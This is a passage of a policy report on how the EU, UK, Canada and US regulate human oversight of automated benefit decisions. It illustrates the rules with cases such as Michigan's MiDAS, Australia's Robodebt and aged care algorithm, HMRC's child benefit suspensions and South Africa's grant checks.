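The later deadline may also cover some new installations. According to the regulation's preamble, the grace period applies to a type and model of system, so one unit lawfully in use before the cut-off covers later copies. A welfare office could install a system in 2029 that another office had first used in 2027, and would have until August 2030 to comply. This gives agencies a reason to buy existing models and avoid changing their design.

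### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain regulates oversight through data protection law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. As before, the rules apply only to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

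The bigger change is that an agency can now make most solely automated decisions of this kind if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

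Stricter conditions still apply to special category data, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. This data includes health information, so a system that assesses disability benefits is likely to have to meet those conditions. A parallel rule for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same test of human involvement but counts a legal effect only if it is adverse.

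Suppose the hypothetical agency operates in Britain with its reviewers on the loop, and they properly check 2,100 of the 10,000 proposed suspensions before these take effect. Only those 2,100 decisions have meaningful human involvement, so the people affected by the other 7,900 are entitled to the safeguards. These people include the 632 whom the agency has wrongly suspended, but each must realise the suspension is wrong and challenge it, and the Act does not require the agency to keep paying them in the meantime.

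If the agency instead has its reviewers sign all 10,000 proposals at 4.2 minutes each, it may argue that every decision had meaningful human involvement, so nobody is entitled to the safeguards. Claimants would still have their ordinary benefit appeals. The new test therefore gives an agency a reason to overstate what its reviewers do, much as the word "solely" did before.

How well the test works will depend on the ICO and the courts. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) it kept the previous version available until it finalised the new one. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, under the ICO's approach to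 employers, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. By that standard, an official who can only reverse a suspension afterwards is not involved in taking the decision.

In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Under data protection law, organisations are generally expected to be able to show that they comply, so an agency that relies on its reviewers should have some record of their work. The Act does not specify what the record must contain.

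### Canada's impact levels

Canada comes closest to requiring human approval of every case, but only for some systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they put a system into production. They must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

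The assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, covering matters such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The law firm Osler explains that the score determines the system's level, from I for the least risk to IV for the greatest. The level rises with how severe, long-lasting and hard to reverse the likely effects are.

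The directive allows the system to decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II (human out of the loop). At levels III and IV, it requires a human to make the final decision (human in the loop).

Whether a human must make the decision therefore depends on the boundary between levels II and III, and the department answers the questionnaire itself. It might describe a suspension as brief and reversible because the agency can pay the arrears later, though a claimant who misses a rent payment would describe it differently. Good answers to the mitigation questions can also lower the score, so a department might avoid the requirement for a human decision by promising other precautions. Publishing the answers gives outsiders a chance to object to them.

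The directive is clearer about who makes a decision than about how carefully they must make it. The initial assessment cannot reveal careless approvals, because the department completes it before officials start using the live system. The directive applies only to federal institutions, but the provinces run most social assistance.

### Oversight in US federal agencies

The rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as access to government services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis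 for deciding applications for critical benefits or continued eligibility, detecting fraud or imposing penalties. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but human oversight alone does not prevent AI from being high-impact.

Agencies had a year to document that they were following a set of minimum practices. Before deployment, they must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, with periodic human review where feasible.

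The memorandum is vague about oversight itself. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", and provide a fail-safe when that is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. Vought gives one example of a case where prior human approval would be impracticable: a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Few benefit suspensions are that urgent, but the memorandum does not require prior human approval for them either.

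The memorandum's requirements for staff are more useful. Agencies must periodically train, assess and oversee the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a test of the overseers themselves. But the memorandum does not define the assessment, so an agency could insert known errors into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches, or it could give the reviewer a multiple-choice quiz.

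The memorandum requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". Agencies can use their existing appeals processes for this. The memorandum does not require payments to continue during an appeal, though other laws may.

An agency that fails to meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI, but limited pilot programs are exempt, subject to conditions. The agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver annually, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Claimants cannot enforce these requirements directly, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. It also does not directly govern the state agencies that run Medicaid and food assistance.

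### Which rules reach fixed-rule programs

The British and Canadian rules do not depend on whether a program uses AI. The British test concerns automated processing of personal data, which includes applying a simple income threshold. GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Canadian government wiki page, describes the directive as covering "AI or other automated systems". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision.

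The EU and US rules are narrower. The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that not every automated decision-making system does this. A program that follows fixed rules will generally fall outside the Act, though some systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge may be covered. M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

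| Rule | Must a person approve every case? | Who can intervene? | Must anyone show that oversight works? | Does it cover fixed-rule programs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Overseers with competence, training and authority | The provider must design for effective oversight, but nobody has to measure the overseers' results | Generally no |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No, but most decisions without meaningful involvement need four safeguards | Someone who can change the outcome | The agency should be able to justify its claim of meaningful involvement | Yes |
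| Canadian directive | Only at levels III and IV | The official who makes the final decision | The department publishes an impact assessment, which does not test officials | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Trained staff, under arrangements the agency chooses | The agency must assess its operators, but chooses how | No |

A fixed-rule scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside both the AI Act and M-25-21. In the EU, a claimant would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national law. An agency could also avoid the AI rules by replacing a learned model with a crude formula, even if the formula made more mistakes.

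Many systems combine learned models with fixed rules. A learned model might choose which claimants to check, and a fixed rule might then suspend anyone whose declared income differs from the tax data. M-25-21 applies to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system. An official appointed to oversee the model might therefore be able to change who gets checked but have no power over the suspensions.

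## What makes the power to restore or withhold a benefit real?

Rules can give an official authority over a computer's result without ensuring that the official can use it. The official may lack the records that would reveal a mistake, or any way to get money to the claimant before the rent is due. Some officials, such as Australia's aged care delegates, don't have even the formal authority.

### What an overseer needs

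Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make enough of a difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
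- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

"Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default, do not give an overseer causal power. In a benefits agency, a "reinstate" button that only adds a request to a queue nobody reads would be a pseudo-option. An unattractive option still counts as real. A caseworker who must write a page of reasons before reversing a suspension has causal power, though the extra work may discourage them from using it.

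An official can have epistemic access without perfect knowledge. But if the screen shows only "income mismatch" and an amount, even the most senior official cannot tell back pay from wages. Self-control fails when someone is exhausted or when the work is so dull that anyone's attention would wander. Time pressure can undermine several conditions at once, because an official may have time neither to learn the facts nor to press the button.

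According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives this link some support. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. But the experiment measured how people felt about a crash, and benefits officials may react differently to a wrong suspension.

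Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep their definition vague about what counts as "sufficient" knowledge or power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much of it a given job requires. An agency can therefore use the four conditions to find out why its oversight is failing, but not to certify that it is good enough.

The EDPS adopts the conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the focus from the official's state of mind to the workplace. The EDPS warns that operators do not always have real authority to depart from a recommendation, since they may feel unqualified to challenge it or fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

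Officials in a benefits agency have reason to fear being blamed for overriding the system. An official who restores a payment to someone who turns out to be a fraudster is personally answerable for the decision, while one who leaves a mistaken suspension in place can blame the computer. Sterz and colleagues add that having to file a report after each override may discourage officials from overriding at all, though accountability can also make them more attentive.

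The European Data Protection Supervisor uses a 2020 British case as an example of oversight without authority. Ofqual, an exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

People can have unfitting intentions without being malicious. The EDPS cites a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on recruitment and lending with 1,400 professionals, in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits agency doesn't seek profit, but its managers may want lower spending or more closed cases, and loyal staff may want the same.

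### What a claimant needs

Even if an overseer meets all four conditions, the claimant could still go without money. Much depends on who has the burden of proof. A claimant who doesn't respond keeps the benefit if the agency must prove ineligibility, but loses it if the claimant must prove eligibility. People don't respond because they have moved house, cannot read the letter or are in hospital, reasons that have little to do with whether they qualify.

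The power to restore a benefit also depends on how quickly the money reaches the claimant. An official may reverse a suspension within an hour, but if the payment system runs once a month, the claimant may wait weeks for it. Agencies seldom have a reason to measure this delay, because their work ends when the official closes the case.

Arrears are the payments the claimant should have received but didn't. Paying them in full corrects the accounts, but it does not undo an eviction or refund loan interest. Those losses call for compensation, which usually involves a separate claim and further proof.

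### Stopping first or hearing first

The US Supreme Court considered the timing of benefit hearings in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), a case brought by New York City welfare recipients. The city gave recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments, and they could object in writing to a more senior official. They could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped. Anyone who won that hearing received the withheld payments.

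The Court held, by five votes to three, that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. Justice Brennan reasoned that stopping them during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone in that position must spend each day looking for food and shelter, which makes it harder to contest the decision.

The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, but the recipient needed adequate notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who had not made the decision under review. The decision-maker had to rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. An official who approves a computer's proposal without hearing from the recipient meets almost none of these requirements.

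Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that the government would keep paying ineligible people during the dispute and would rarely recover the money, because the recipients could not repay it. He also predicted that agencies would investigate new applicants for longer before granting benefits. The second objection is more troubling, because the ruling protected people who already had a benefit and could leave those still waiting for one worse off.

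The Court later limited the principle in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. The justices weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. They thought the hardship would probably be less severe because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and that written medical evidence made an oral hearing less useful.

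Continuing a benefit during an appeal is a compromise between cutting it before any hearing and holding a hearing before every cut. Under the federal rules for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, a state must normally give ten days' notice before it cuts someone's services. If the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the services generally continue until the decision. If the person loses, the state may try to recover the cost of those services, which could deter eligible people who are unsure of winning.

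Suppose the hypothetical agency lets a month's suspensions take effect at once, including the 800 wrong ones. If 60% of the wrongly suspended people complain and restoration takes 30 days, those 480 people lose a combined 14,400 days of benefits. The 320 who don't complain never get their benefits back.

If the agency instead reviews every case beforehand and catches half the errors, 400 wrong suspensions take effect. Of the 400 people affected, 240 complain and together lose 7,200 payment-days, and 160 never get their benefits back. But the review also delays the 9,200 correct suspensions. If it takes 14 days, the agency overpays by 128,800 payment-days.

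The table also includes a version of payment pending appeal, in which everyone gets ten days' notice and anyone who objects is paid for another 30 days. The figures are based on the assumptions that 60% of wrongly targeted people object in time, 10% of correctly targeted people also object, and appeals always reach the right result.

| Procedure | Wrong suspensions that take effect | Payment-days lost before restoration | People never restored | Overpaid days |
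| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend first | 800 | 14,400 | 320 | 0 |
| Review first and catch half the errors | 400 | 7,200 | 160 | 128,800 |
| Give notice and keep paying those who object | 320 | 0 | 320 | 119,600 |

Payment pending appeal protects everyone who objects but none of the 320 people who stay silent. Prior review helps half of them without their having to do anything. If they would otherwise have gone without a benefit for a year, prior review saves 65,600 payment-days, with about two overpaid days for each day saved. Payment pending appeal saves 14,400 payment-days, with more than eight overpaid days for each.

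An agency that considers a wrongly lost day no worse than an overpaid day would therefore suspend benefits before reviewing them. The reasoning in Goldberg implies that the lost day is much worse, at least for people with no savings. Faster review would also change the balance. If the agency finished its reviews in seven days, the overpaid days would fall to 64,400, slightly fewer than the days it saved.

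### When silence becomes fraud or debt

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find that a claimant had committed fraud without any official judging the case. A federal appeals court described the process in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), based on the claimants' allegations. MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked only part of the quarter could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

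The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, which many former claimants no longer checked. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system found fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a missed message is not evidence of intent. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect both from wages and tax refunds.

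The agency's own review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those, nearly 10,000, were also wrong. The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, though officials may have handled different kinds of cases.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded money to people it had wrongly penalised, but compensation took longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that claimants could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, seven years after the automated findings ended.

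Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by spreading annual incomes from tax data evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

The agency asked people like her to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the agency could use the average to calculate a debt. Previously, officers had often obtained the payslips from employers. The new process saved that work by moving the burden of proof to people who might have left the job years earlier.

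The EDPS treats Robodebt as a failure of intentions because, in theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the results, but they had targets to meet. That explanation seems incomplete. An official who knew only a person's total annual earnings could not have known what that person earned in a particular fortnight, and many debts went out without an official examining them. Better motives would have helped mainly by prompting staff to ask for the missing payslips.

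In 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay a further A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to another A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission that found the scheme unlawful proposed outside monitoring of automated decisions.

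### Staff who could stop payments but had not seen the payroll

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used officials when it suspended child benefit payments in 2025. People who move abroad usually lose the benefit, so HMRC asked the Home Office to match its claimants against airline passenger data. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated what followed in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

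The data recorded people's intention to travel, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. People who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. HMRC knew about some of these weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed about one match in eight.

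HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants as soon as it opened an enquiry, and found 61% of them ineligible. It took this as support for suspending first. But 1,411 of them were eligible and had lost their payments while they proved where they lived.

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the wider rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search also grew from covering 12 months of travel to covering five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

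HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made every suspension manually, with guidance. On this account, staff had clear causal power but lacked epistemic access, because HMRC held payroll records that would have cleared many of these people and had decided not to check those records first.

Claimants had a month to prove that they lived in Britain, and those who did not respond lost the benefit. HMRC asked for evidence such as return tickets, which someone who had never travelled would struggle to provide. People whose flights were to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

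Complaints led HMRC to change its approach in October. It trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the total. Other claimants could now confirm their eligibility by phone. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average for reinstatement.

HMRC's chief executive gave later figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 people were eligible and found 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often travel through the Republic of Ireland, 744 of the 826 people were eligible. At the end of December, at least two months after the last suspensions, HMRC had still not cleared about 1,600 of the people it eventually found eligible.

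The 9,300 may include some eligible people who never replied. HMRC restored and backdated payments for those it cleared, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC cited the low level of compensation and complaints when discussing claimants' experience. Low compensation is weak evidence of low harm when claimants have to show financial loss or distress to receive it.

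Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records first and given people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Giving the 9,300 ineligible people a month's notice in 2025 would have added about £1.6 million in payments at 2026–27 rates, assuming the average family size of 1.7 children. That is less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved.

The revised process still selects many eligible people. Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible people. That share may rise, because HMRC confirmed eligible people faster than ineligible ones in the first rollout. But eligible people who are selected now keep their payments while they answer, provided they answer in time.

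### An appeal that could not hear new evidence

A hearing before payments stop protects people who already receive a benefit. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows what can happen to applicants. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 a month. People must apply online, and automated checks then look for other income.

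In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025), a judge of the High Court in Pretoria, examined these checks. One check searched government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other, which was fully automated, added up the deposits in the applicant's bank account and took precedence if the two disagreed. An applicant whose deposits exceeded R624 in a month was refused, even if the money was a one-off gift or belonged to a relative who shared the account.

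Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, whose human members had the causal power to reverse the refusal. But the regulations denied the members epistemic access by barring applicants from submitting any evidence they had not provided with the original application. The online form did not let applicants upload extra documents either, so a tribunal member could not consider a new letter explaining that a deposit was someone else's money.

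The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. But the National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large programme, and argued that a wider appeal could correct its mistakes.

Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that these checks were unreasonable and served to keep eligible people out to save money. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the problem lies in the institution's intentions rather than any individual official's, so an honest and careful tribunal member could do little about it.

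About 14 million people applied in March 2023 and the government approved 8.3 million, though it estimated that 18.3 million had incomes low enough to qualify. The gap does not measure the computer's mistakes, because some people never applied and others were rejected for valid reasons. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers told the appeal court almost all appeals fail, but this is their claim, not a court finding.

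The High Court's order would let applicants bring new evidence on appeal. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the order also requires the government to deal with late and missing payments to people it has already approved. Even after approval, these people could not rely on being paid.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether online-only applications unfairly exclude people without phones or internet access. They had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). In January 2025 the High Court gave applicants the right to bring new evidence, but they cannot yet count on it, because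 an appeal in South Africa normally suspends the order under challenge.

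## What happens when officials may not change the computer's result?

In South Africa, tribunal members could reverse a refusal but could not look at new evidence. In Australia's aged care system, by contrast, officials may spend up to three hours learning about a person's needs, but the law does not let them change the funding level that a computer then works out.

The restriction took effect on 1 November 2025 with the start of Support at Home, a federal program that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and a second gives the person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for a place. An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result.

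The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the IAT as using "a rules-based algorithm". HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the government insists the IAT is not artificial intelligence.

### From answers to a funding level

Support at Home has eight levels of ongoing funding, which ran from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year when the program began. Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law explain how the first algorithm chooses between them. It takes account of three things:

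- what the person can and cannot do
- how well the help they already have meets their needs
- "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help

The third step uses regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. An official noted in an email of 19 October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two steps but not these equations. A person could not have calculated their own level from the rules alone.

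Some of the answers are scores from clinical tests. The IAT contains 11 validated tests, covering areas including memory, mobility, continence and depression, and assessors use those that apply to the person. Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that using the notes was "not practical", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. She said they still mattered because they helped the assessor write a support plan, which describes the services the person needs.

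Suppose a woman can shower only because her husband lifts her in and out, and the assessor types a note that he will have back surgery next month. The note can shape her support plan, but it cannot raise her funding unless one of the fixed questions captures the same fact. The plan may then recommend more help than her funding covers.

### What the delegate decides

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, a delegate decides whether to approve a person's access to services (section 65) and at what funding level (section 78). The delegate must decide the level by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, and the department interprets rule 81-10 as allowing no ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces.

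Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked officials at the inquiry what the delegate was for. "They're basically handed information, and they can't change it, but they're the decision maker," he said. Atkinson answered that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

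The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has since made it easier for delegates to have wrong answers corrected. The 29 June version of its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) adds guidance on returning the IAT to the assessor for amendment. If the assessor recorded that a man can climb stairs when he cannot, the delegate can have the answer corrected and a new result calculated. This resembles what Chiodo and colleagues call involved interaction, the kind of oversight they consider most promising. But the delegate can change the level only by having answers corrected. If every answer is right and the level is still plainly too low, the delegate must approve it.

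The rule against fettering a discretion does not help the older person either, because Parliament gave the delegate no discretion. A better legal argument might be that section 78 requires the rules to prescribe the method, and the rules do not contain the equations. The department could reply that it uses the same approach for funding residential care.

Officials could not tell the inquiry how many times delegates had challenged an algorithm's outcome. Without that number, nobody can tell whether delegates catch errors or simply sign off on the outcome. Some errors are also hard to spot from the record. According to its manual, the department wants assessors to have people demonstrate everyday tasks where possible, but about 24% of assessments took place by phone, where an assessor can only ask about those tasks.

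### How the override disappeared

The department started work on the IAT in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the senators that these assessors could override its result. A national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments in three months. The department used these assessments to develop the classification system.

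It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data was good enough for a system that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments in 2024–25, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants also found that fewer than 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

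According to the officials' evidence, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024, to remove the override. Assessors do not seem to have heard about the decision for some time. HelloCare reports that a May 2025 guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so.

On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the program began, senior officials exchanged an email headed "Dot points on override" that set out the legal position. The new manual came out on 31 October, the day before the change. Under it, assessors were not to use the override to alter an ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4, but they could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term services, such as end-of-life care. Managers prepared to phone every assessment organisation that day with the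 news.

The override button therefore stayed on the screen. An assessor who pressed it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract. Sterz and colleagues would probably call this a pseudo-option, at least for ongoing home support.

The department also prepared answers for staff. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The department cited the 22,000 assessments and explained that assessors still use judgement when they fill in the tool. Another question was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The answer was no, although they could choose culturally appropriate tests.

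The trial supports the new rule less than this answer implies. A large set of assessments helps a department build a formula, but it does not show that the formula gives the right level when nobody may correct it. The formula also changed after the trial. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, one of the parties that wanted the override back, says officials confirmed that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also said there was no consultation on the final version.

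### The government's reasons

Greg Pugh, the first assistant secretary responsible for home support, told the inquiry that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs received very different funding, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level 4, then the highest level, but the figure reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

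The regional gap is good evidence of inconsistency. Some places have older or sicker residents, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than twofold difference. The unspent money is harder to interpret. People may have had more funding than they needed, or they may have saved it for later or failed to find a provider with available staff.

The department also argues that aged care funding is limited, so higher funding for one person leaves less for others. The average step between levels is a little under A$10,000 a year. If assessors raised 10,000 people by one level each, the extra cost would be nearly A$100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the A$43.8 billion aged care budget. If assessors were more generous, the extra cost could be several times that.

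In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the system's independent watchdog, disputes that limiting home care saves money. She estimates that taxpayers pay around A$123,000 a year for a person in residential care and A$30,000 for a person supported at home. On those figures, delaying one person's move into residential care by a year would pay for raising about nine others by one funding level. The argument depends on whether higher funding delays the move, and by how much. People who enter residential care also tend to need more help, so keeping them at home would probably cost more than the home care average.

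The Inspector-General accepts that the algorithm's purpose is consistency, but she thinks that it and other features of the program also serve to ration access and limit spending. She asked the government to allow clinical assessors, by 31 December 2026, to override inappropriate outcomes.

### Wrong answers or a wrong formula

When the press reported cases of people with serious needs getting too little help, the department answered that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". Pugh also said that the tool was only as strong as the information entered into it. Monique Ryan, a doctor and independent MP, replied that the input might be right and the output "entirely wrong" (*DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, The Medical Republic).

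A wrong result can come from an assessor's mistake or from the formula itself, and the two need different remedies. If an assessor enters a wrong answer, somebody can correct it and run the algorithm again. But if the formula gives too little weight to dementia, for example, even careful assessors will get the same wrong result every time, and more training will not help.

The clinical tests could also introduce errors, because even small error rates add up over 11 tests. If each test had an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong score, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong score. Few people take all 11, and many wrong scores would leave the level unchanged, so the true effect is smaller. But the calculation suggests why a tool built from validated tests still needs to be validated as a whole.

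Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that even an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of older people receiving incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more when their clients have higher funding, and the examples don't show how common incorrect outcomes are. Still, 150 examples are enough to justify a proper check of the formula.

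The priority algorithm has drawn similar complaints. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. The Inspector-General wants a review of whether this algorithm accounts for cognitive impairment and the combined effect of several needs.

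The ban may also make assessors' answers less accurate. An assessor who thinks the level will be too low cannot change it, but can record that the person needs a little more help than they really do. This would give assessors back some discretion, but nobody could see or audit how they used it. It would also distort the data that the department uses to refine the algorithm.

### What the reviews show

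A person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Pugh told the inquiry that the department had registered about 800 requests for review since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 of those (13%).

The correct interpretation of that rate depends partly on how many of the 181 requests ended without a decision on the merits, for example because the person withdrew. The figures below are for an invented agency that has closed 500 requests.

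| Outcome | Requests | Share of all closed requests | Share of those affirmed or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmed | 90 | 18% | 43% |
| Changed | 120 | 24% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 200 | 40% | – |
| Without standing | 90 | 18% | – |

The agency changed about a quarter of the decisions that people challenged, but more than half of those it actually considered. The second figure is the better guide to what happens to someone who sees a review through, but the 200 withdrawals make both figures uncertain. In aged care, some people may withdraw because an assessor has corrected the mistake or offered a new assessment. Others may give up, move into residential care or die. Some requests without standing could come from relatives, since a daughter who writes on her mother's behalf may have no right to a review unless she is a registered supporter.

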